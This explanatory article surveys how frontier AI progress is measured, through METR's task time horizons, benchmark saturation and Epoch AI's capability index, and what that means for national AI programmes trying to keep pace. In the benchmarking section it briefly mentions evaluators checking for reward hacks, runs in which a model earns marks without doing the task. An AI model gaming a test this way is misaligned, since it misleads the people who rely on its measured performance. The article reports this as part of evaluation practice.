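# How fast frontier AI is improving, and whether national AI programmes can keep pace

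## Frontier models, national programmes and what it means to keep pace

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can write software, translate, summarise a contract and work through a mathematical proof, whereas earlier AI systems each did one job. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the models at or near the frontier. Governments elsewhere have responded with national programmes, which fund or subsidise the building of AI models or the computing capacity for them. Whether those programmes can keep pace depends on how fast the frontier moves, which is hard to measure.

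Model counts give a first indication of which countries are developing advanced AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses the research group Epoch AI's dataset of "notable" models. Companies working without academic partners built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities working alone built one. The United States accounts for 50, China for 30 and South Korea for 5. The web version of the relevant chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, perhaps because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its dataset. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier" because Epoch AI's curators pick models by hand for citations or historical importance as well as for record results. South Korea's five notable models may therefore include none near the frontier.

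Fewer developers compete at the very top. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on 3 December 2026 in a comparison that the engineer Sebastian Raschka maintains, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The best model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### How developers train and release a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it. The developer sets the parameters to random values, then feeds the model text and has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. This stage, called pre-training, runs over trillions of tokens. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model on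 examples of good answers, then has it attempt problems and strengthens the behaviour that led to success, a method called reinforcement learning.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training a model takes. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations. Many current models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count. Based on the incomplete disclosures that Stanford HAI collected, leading models appear to train on tens of trillions of tokens over more than 100 days.

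OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their largest models, so outsiders have to estimate how much compute was used to train them. Epoch AI bases its estimates on a model's design and training data, or on which chips the developer used and for how long. If it can't do either, it may infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark performance with that of models whose compute it knows. Estimates made this way provide little evidence that more compute makes models more capable, because they are already based on capability.

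Developers also differ in what they release. They offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an interface that lets customers send requests to the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and adapt them. Developers usually release nothing more, and the term "open-weight" covers neither the training data nor the code, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A ministry or university may also lack the hardware to run a model that it can download for free. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and one published set-up for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips.

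### Benchmarks, and how they wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Some benchmarks are exams, scored by the percentage of correct answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects, and MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems.

Testing a model on longer work, such as repairing a program, requires a more elaborate procedure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the one used by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes results back to it, and tune this arrangement on a small practice set. They then run the model six times on each task in the test set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for "reward hacks", runs in which the model earned the marks without doing the job. A different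 scaffold or a tighter token limit can change the result, so a score applies to the model and its set-up together.

Scores also have sampling error. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error is roughly the square root of s(1 − s)/n. At 90 per cent on 500 questions, that is 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead over a rival is weak evidence that a model is better.

This matters most when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models solve nearly all of it and it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computing an index S = exp(−R²). The index approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 94 per cent and the fifth-best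 92. The method counts the 400 questions as 20, their square root, to stop very large test sets from dominating. The standard error of the gap is then about 8 points, R is 0.25 and S is 0.94. If the top five scores had ranged from 60 per cent down to 40, S would be 0.19.

On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were highly saturated, with S at 0.7 or more. That share depends heavily on the square-root rule. Counting all 400 questions in the example above lowers S from 0.94 to 0.29. Across the real benchmarks, the switch to full counting left the ranking much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per cent of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the share of benchmarks rated highly saturated. Older tests and smaller tests tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made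 no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because the sample included only four private benchmarks.

Saturation makes long-run growth hard to measure. Scores on a test have to flatten as they near 100 per cent, whether improvement in the models' underlying ability is slowing, steady or speeding up. If the leading score goes from 40 to 80 to 95 per cent in successive years, it looks like a slowdown even if the models are improving as fast as before. Test-makers respond with harder tests, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that this leaves nothing on which to draw a long-term trend line. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* names the shortage of benchmarks that span enough generations of models as the limiting factor in its analysis.

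Averaging many tests into one index helps only partly, because the individual tests also become too easy. The testing company Artificial Analysis switched its much-cited Intelligence Index to a new version with a different set of tests in September 2026. HeadTopics reports that Raschka gets around this by comparing all models on one fixed version of an index. METR's long tasks are also becoming too easy. When METR introduced an enlarged set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it conceded that the latest models already failed relatively few of them.

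Followers (public or private developers whose best model is behind the frontier) can look better than they are on benchmarks that no longer separate the strongest models. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Indian models post their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, while the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on either. Developers may leave out a test for other reasons, such as cost. Still, these two tests have largely stopped separating the strongest models, so they are a poor way for a government to compare its model with the frontier.

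### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The handiest way to state the speed is the doubling time, D. Starting from x₀, after t months the quantity is

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/D)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/D

The second line is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. This is why charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same amount. On that axis, exponential growth is a straight line, an acceleration bends the line upward and a slowdown bends it downward. On an ordinary axis, all three can look like the same steepening curve.

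A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR originally estimated in 2025 that time horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which is growth of about 10 times a year. Over two years, the slower rate gives a factor of about 11 and the faster one a factor of about 100.

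Small errors in D therefore make a large difference to annual growth. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis from early 2026, gives a doubling time of 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025 together and 3 months for those from 2025 alone. Doubling every 4 months amounts to 8-fold growth a year, while doubling every 3 months amounts to 16-fold growth.

Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12/log₂ g months. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, which means it doubles every 7 months. For comparison, according to The Indian Express, Gordon Moore of Intel originally saw the density of components on a chip doubling roughly every year.

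This works only if ratios of the quantity are meaningful. They are for hours and arithmetic operations, since eight hours is twice as long as four, but mostly not for test scores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better, and a small difference in score may reflect a large or a trivial difference in ability. Scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks, have the same limitation, so a score of 160 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 80.

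### What governments pay for

National programmes take three main forms, and some countries combine them. Public research teams train models with state money, as Swiss institutions did with Apertus. Subsidised companies, as in South Korea, receive chips or funds from the government and build models that they also hope to sell. Shared computing centres give researchers and firms access to machines that they could not afford alone. Infrastructure made up 80 per cent of new national AI projects in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). CNAS, a Washington think tank, tracks 184 such projects.

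Programmes that do build models can either train one from scratch, beginning with random parameters, or take someone else's open-weight model and train it further on, say, local-language text. Most projects that disclose a base model have adapted a foreign one. Adaptation is cheap and can give a ministry a respectable model within months, but most of the model's ability comes from the original developer. A high score for an adapted model is therefore weak evidence that the country could have built it, or could build its successor if foreign companies stopped publishing weights. Training from scratch addresses that concern but costs more, and CNAS judges that all the from-scratch models in its index are far behind the frontier.

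### Three meanings of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" could mean matching the frontier, so that the best national model is as capable as the best model anywhere. It could also mean holding the lag constant or shortening it, where the lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. People switch between these three meanings, which would require very different things of a national programme.

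Holding a constant lag sounds like the modest option. It requires the follower to improve exactly as fast as the frontier does, indefinitely. Take a frontier whose time horizon doubles every 4 months, and a follower that stays 12 months behind:

| | Frontier | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 hours | 1 hour | 8 | 7 hours |
| After 1 year | 64 hours | 8 hours | 8 | 56 hours |
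| After 2 years | 512 hours | 64 hours | 8 | 448 hours |

The lag stays constant, and so does the ratio, which is 2^(L/D) for a lag of L months and a doubling time of D months, but the absolute gap grows eightfold every year. Whether that is a failure depends on what the model is for. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it beats a model from Meta at that job. The distance to the frontier doesn't matter to a translation office, but it does matter to a company selling against frontier models or an agency defending networks against people who use them.

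A follower that stays a fixed number of months behind the frontier also stays behind by a fixed ratio only if the doubling time is constant. With a doubling time of 7 months, a follower 12 months behind trails the frontier by a ratio of 3.3. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months and the follower stays 12 months behind, the ratio rises to 10. The follower would have to cut its lag to about 6 months to bring the ratio back to 3.3.

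To reduce its lag, a follower has to improve faster than the leaders for a while. In the table's example, going from 12 months behind to 6 over two years would require the follower to make 30 months of frontier progress in 24. Its doubling time would have to be 3.2 months, compared with 4 at the frontier, which means growing more than 13-fold a year rather than 8-fold.

Claims about catching up often give a model's score as a percentage of the leader's. On a nearly saturated test, a model at 92 per cent has 98 per cent of the score of a leader at 94, but that figure is almost no help in working out how many months behind the model is. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, has published estimates of both the score gap and the time lag. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives Mozilla's July 2026 estimate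 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.3 percentage points across leading benchmarks, which looks close to parity. In September Mozilla used METR's data to put the lag at about 4.4 months, with the closed models' time horizon doubling every 5.5 months. By the formula above, the closed models could then finish tasks about 1.7 times as long as the open-weight models could.

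## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can finish

METR's chart of time horizons has become the best-known picture of AI progress, and investors study it as closely as researchers do. METR expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. The organisation split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 and has about 30 staff. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that most of METR's money comes from private philanthropies, and that the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

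### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that a program can mark. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. Another seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each counted as eight hours long. METR wrote the remaining 66, single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, so that it could also test models from before 2023. For example, picking out the shell script from four files takes a person about 3 seconds, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a trading simulator by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

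METR then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and their 800-odd attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people succeed in 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR had no human timings for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

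Next, the AI model attempts every task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n to stop large families from dominating. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

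Here t is the length of the task in human time, p(t) is the probability that the model succeeds, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, h/t is 1, the odds are even and the model succeeds half the time.

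Suppose a model makes nine runs at each of four task lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes out of 9 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

Every time the task gets four times longer, the odds fall to a quarter, so β is 1. The odds are 8 to 1 at 15 minutes and 2 to 1 at 1 hour, so they are even at 2 hours. The model's time horizon is therefore 2 hours, even though it never attempted a two-hour task. Real results never fit a curve this exactly, so METR uses a computer to find the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

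The same curve gives the horizon for any other success probability p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80 per cent the term in brackets is 1/4, so the model in the example has an 80 per cent horizon of 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones, but the ratio can be larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. That corresponds to a β of about 0.6, a much flatter curve than the one in the example, and flat curves make the 50 per cent point hard to locate.

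### What the hours refer to

The hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time a model can work unattended. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Thomas Kwa's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), describes a horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50 per cent success rate. "Serial" means the work must happen in sequence. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

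An employer also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes under the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the 50 per cent figure is partly an average of tasks the model can do reliably and tasks it can't do at all. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more, and METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at that level.

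The human in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. People who already know the code can be far quicker. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own software. The kind of work matters even more. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The horizons METR gives for models are in hours of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity work with clear instructions and checkable results.

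### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a growth rate, METR regresses the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon on its release date:

log₂ h = a + b × d

If the date d is measured in months, the doubling time is 1/b months. Suppose the model in the table above, with its 2-hour horizon, came out 12 months after a predecessor with a 15-minute horizon. The horizon doubled three times in 12 months, so the doubling time is 4 months. With more than two models, METR fits the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points.

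Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons. A model with the same results would get the same horizon if it had come out five years earlier, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth. METR found exponential growth when it plotted the horizons over time, although Jonas Moss (2026) reports in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that four differently shaped curves fit about equally well.

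Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about 7 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Their data ran from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon gave almost the same doubling time, 204 days. But o3 was well above the trend line, an early hint that growth had sped up.

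In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. METR published doubling times under both suites, and the figures for the original one include models that came out after Kwa and colleagues' first estimate:

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
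|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time, models since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figure for Time Horizon 1.1 is a hybrid, because METR did not retest the three oldest models and reused their original horizons.

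A later starting date and the newer task suite both shorten the doubling time in this table. Under either suite, growth since 2024 is about twice as fast as growth since 2019. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend steeper, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It changed its testing software at the same time, but judged that this accounted for only a small share of the change.

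A rough check supports the 89-day doubling time. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR tested in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. That is about 3.6 doublings in 11 months, or one every 3.1 months.

The strongest models soon outgrew this suite too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks they expected would take people far longer in their update of 20 November 2026. They also included open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did less well. Some of the abilities they measured were still improving exponentially.

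### Why a single model's horizon is so uncertain

METR's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is far from exact, as are its figures for other models. On Time Horizon 1.1, METR puts the previous version, Opus 4.5, at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of runs, allowing repeats at each stage, and fits the curve again. It does this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results.

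Opus 4.6's horizon is even harder to estimate, because the model had nearly reached the suite's ceiling. To rule out a horizon of 60 hours, for example, METR would need tasks of about that length that the model fails, but no task in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. If a random draw of tasks leaves out most of the five the model never solved, very little in the data pulls the curve down to 50 per cent.

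The flatness of the curve makes this worse. For example, a model might have a β of 0.5, a little below the value for Opus 4.5, and its longest tasks might take 16 hours. If it succeeds on 60 per cent of them, the odds of success are 1.5 and the horizon is 16 × 1.5², or 36 hours. The horizon rises to 64 hours at 67 per cent, where the odds are 2, and to 144 hours at 75 per cent, where the odds are 3. A difference of 15 percentage points, which a few tasks could easily produce, therefore multiplies the horizon by four. With a β of 1, the same difference would only double it.

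Critics were complaining about the small number of tasks well before Opus 4.6. The Decoder, reporting on Opus 4.5 in late 2025, wrote that METR's test covered only 14 samples and referred readers to Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* (2025). That number can describe only part of the suite, which then had 170 tasks, but the objection holds for tasks near a model's horizon, and much shorter or longer tasks add little to the estimate. One reader of Goel's piece quoted the interval for Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and said there wasn't enough data to draw reliable conclusions. Another replied that many different curves give the same exponential trend. Both can be right, since the first was discussing the estimate for a single model and the second the trend across all of them.

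METR's own staff make a similar criticism. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, another note for METR (2026), recalculates the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways. Leaving out the public tasks, which are about 15 per cent of the total, cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

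The slope of the fitted curve also affects the horizon. A logistic curve that fits the long tasks well tends to give very short ones a success rate of almost 100 per cent, yet strong models occasionally fail trivial tasks. Accommodating those failures flattens the curve, which moves the 50 per cent point towards longer tasks. Barry tested this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Before March 2026, a mistake in METR's code had also flattened the curves, raising recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to a quarter.

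The human times are also uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By Barry's analysis, 80 per cent of single human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of estimates fall within a factor of 4. The tasks that look longest are likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam include many who got lucky. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30 per cent, though Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

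Other corrections raise the estimated horizons instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages. A failed attempt suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times indicate, and including these attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

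Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves, partly because the models share most of the errors. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high and the slope barely changes. The data also cover a long span, with more than 14 doublings between GPT-2's 2 seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If the newest horizons really are 30 per cent too high, the error is less than half a doubling and would alter a trend fitted over the whole period by about 3 per cent. In a single year with a doubling every 89 days, or about four doublings, the same error would matter about three and a half times as much. Claims that growth sped up or slowed down within the past year are therefore much less certain than the long-run trend. Kwa reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated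 in 2025 if its estimates of the longest tasks are systematically off.

### Whether every tenfold rise is the same step

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption in October 2026. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, starting from a version of METR's formula in which every AI has the same slope:

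ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α stands for the AI's ability. Their first statistical model replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend but never slope downward. All 26 AIs share the same f, so it describes how the time a task takes humans converts into difficulty for AI in general. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI, but this did no better than the simpler formula, probably because there was too little data to fit each curve.

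Their second statistical model uses item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the AIs' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, based on which AIs succeeded at which tasks. A task's difficulty is f(log₂ t) plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself, so two half-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The model also accounts for how repeated runs of an AI on the same task tend to agree. For 83 per cent of the pairs of an AI and a task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. Running an AI eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

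Nguyen and Fithian fitted each approach on four-fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the rest. Both of their statistical models had lower errors than the simpler formula on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The fitted curve f is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On METR's tasks, one that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A government whose model had just reached 30 minutes from 3 would be wrong to expect the next tenfold increase to be as easy.

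This affects METR's trend line less than one might expect. After rescaling, the ability estimates (α) from Nguyen and Fithian's second statistical model matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The flat stretch has only a small effect because METR's method rates each AI using results on tasks of every length. METR's figures work well as a scale of ability, on which each doubling represents a roughly equal gain, but between 2 and 30 minutes they are unreliable as literal task lengths.

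Frontier models had passed that range by early 2025, so the flat stretch no longer affects comparisons among them, though it can still affect comparisons with weaker followers. Another flat stretch may exist among much longer tasks, because Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond that. If difficulty levels off again for tasks of several days, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the models. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while the models keep getting better.

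## Measuring progress by combining many benchmarks

METR's time horizons come from one organisation's tasks, most of them in software. The other main way to track long-run progress is to pool results from dozens of existing benchmarks. This takes little work, because researchers can reuse scores that others have collected. But no single benchmark covers the whole period. Most saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and newer ones can be too hard to distinguish between older models. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better.

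### Putting models and tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched 38 benchmarks together with a simple formula. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, with capability and difficulty in place of the time horizon and the length of the task. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The formula is easier to work with after taking the logarithm of the odds, where s is the score:

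ln(s / (1 − s)) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

Suppose an old model and a new one have no test in common, but a third model has taken both of their tests. The results are invented, and both tests have a slope of 1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not taken |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not taken | 50% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, the old model's capability is also 0, because it gets half of that test right. The middle model scores 88 per cent on the easy test, which means odds of about 7.3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so the middle model's capability is 2. Its log odds on the hard test are −2, so that test's difficulty is 4. The new model gets half of the hard test right, so its capability is also 4, which is 4 units above the old model's.

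The answer depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty and the new model's capability would both come out at 3. One model in the middle isn't enough to work out a slope, so the method needs many models with scores on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any steady growth in the results comes from the scores.

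Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, so a wide range of difficulties would fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard these tests are. Some of that uncertainty also affects the capability estimates for the strongest models, because the newest tests are the ones that still distinguish between them.

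### How Epoch AI fixed the scale

The expected scores depend only on the product α_b(C_m − D_b), so they stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of these are doubled and every slope is halved. The zero and unit of the scale are therefore arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI uses the same framework with continually updated data, and Epoch AI rescaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

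Those two models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit equals roughly 24 ECI points, and WinoGrande's difficulty is near 87. If Epoch AI had set the two models at 0 and 100 instead, the frontier would be gaining five times as many points a year with no difference in the models. The ratio between two gaps stays the same whatever values the two models are given, so a gap of 20 points on the current scale would still be twice as large as a gap of 10.

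Equal gaps in score may not be equal improvements. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The objection seems right, because a differently shaped curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently, which would bend a trend that now looks straight.

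Benchmarks also differ in how steeply their scores rise with general capability. In Epoch AI's current fit, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A fast rise on a steep benchmark can therefore reflect quite a small gain in general capability.

Epoch AI recalculates all its scores as new results arrive, so older models' scores change too. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September they were 162.5 and 161.7. Epoch AI then switched to a Bayesian method, which gives each model a range of plausible capabilities with a probability attached. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the switch changed scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. It also lets Epoch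 AI estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. The probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable is 99 per cent against Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72 per cent against Claude Opus 5.5. A lead of a point or two on the ECI is weak evidence that one model is more capable, especially if the two scores come from different months.

### The trend and the latest scores

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI gets each rate by drawing a straight line through the scores of models that were the best of their kind on release. The non-reasoning line includes 10 models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the reasoning line includes 13, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

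| Released | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (anchor) |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 (anchor) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 174 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score within days, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

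Ho and colleagues suggest reading the scale in terms of jumps between well-known models. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5. The first jump took 29 months and the second took 15.

The September trend line predicted a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range, about five months ahead of the line. Part of the difference could come from the change of method, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. Fable 5.2 tied with GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes it less likely that the result was a fluke in testing one model, though both scores depend on many of the same benchmarks.

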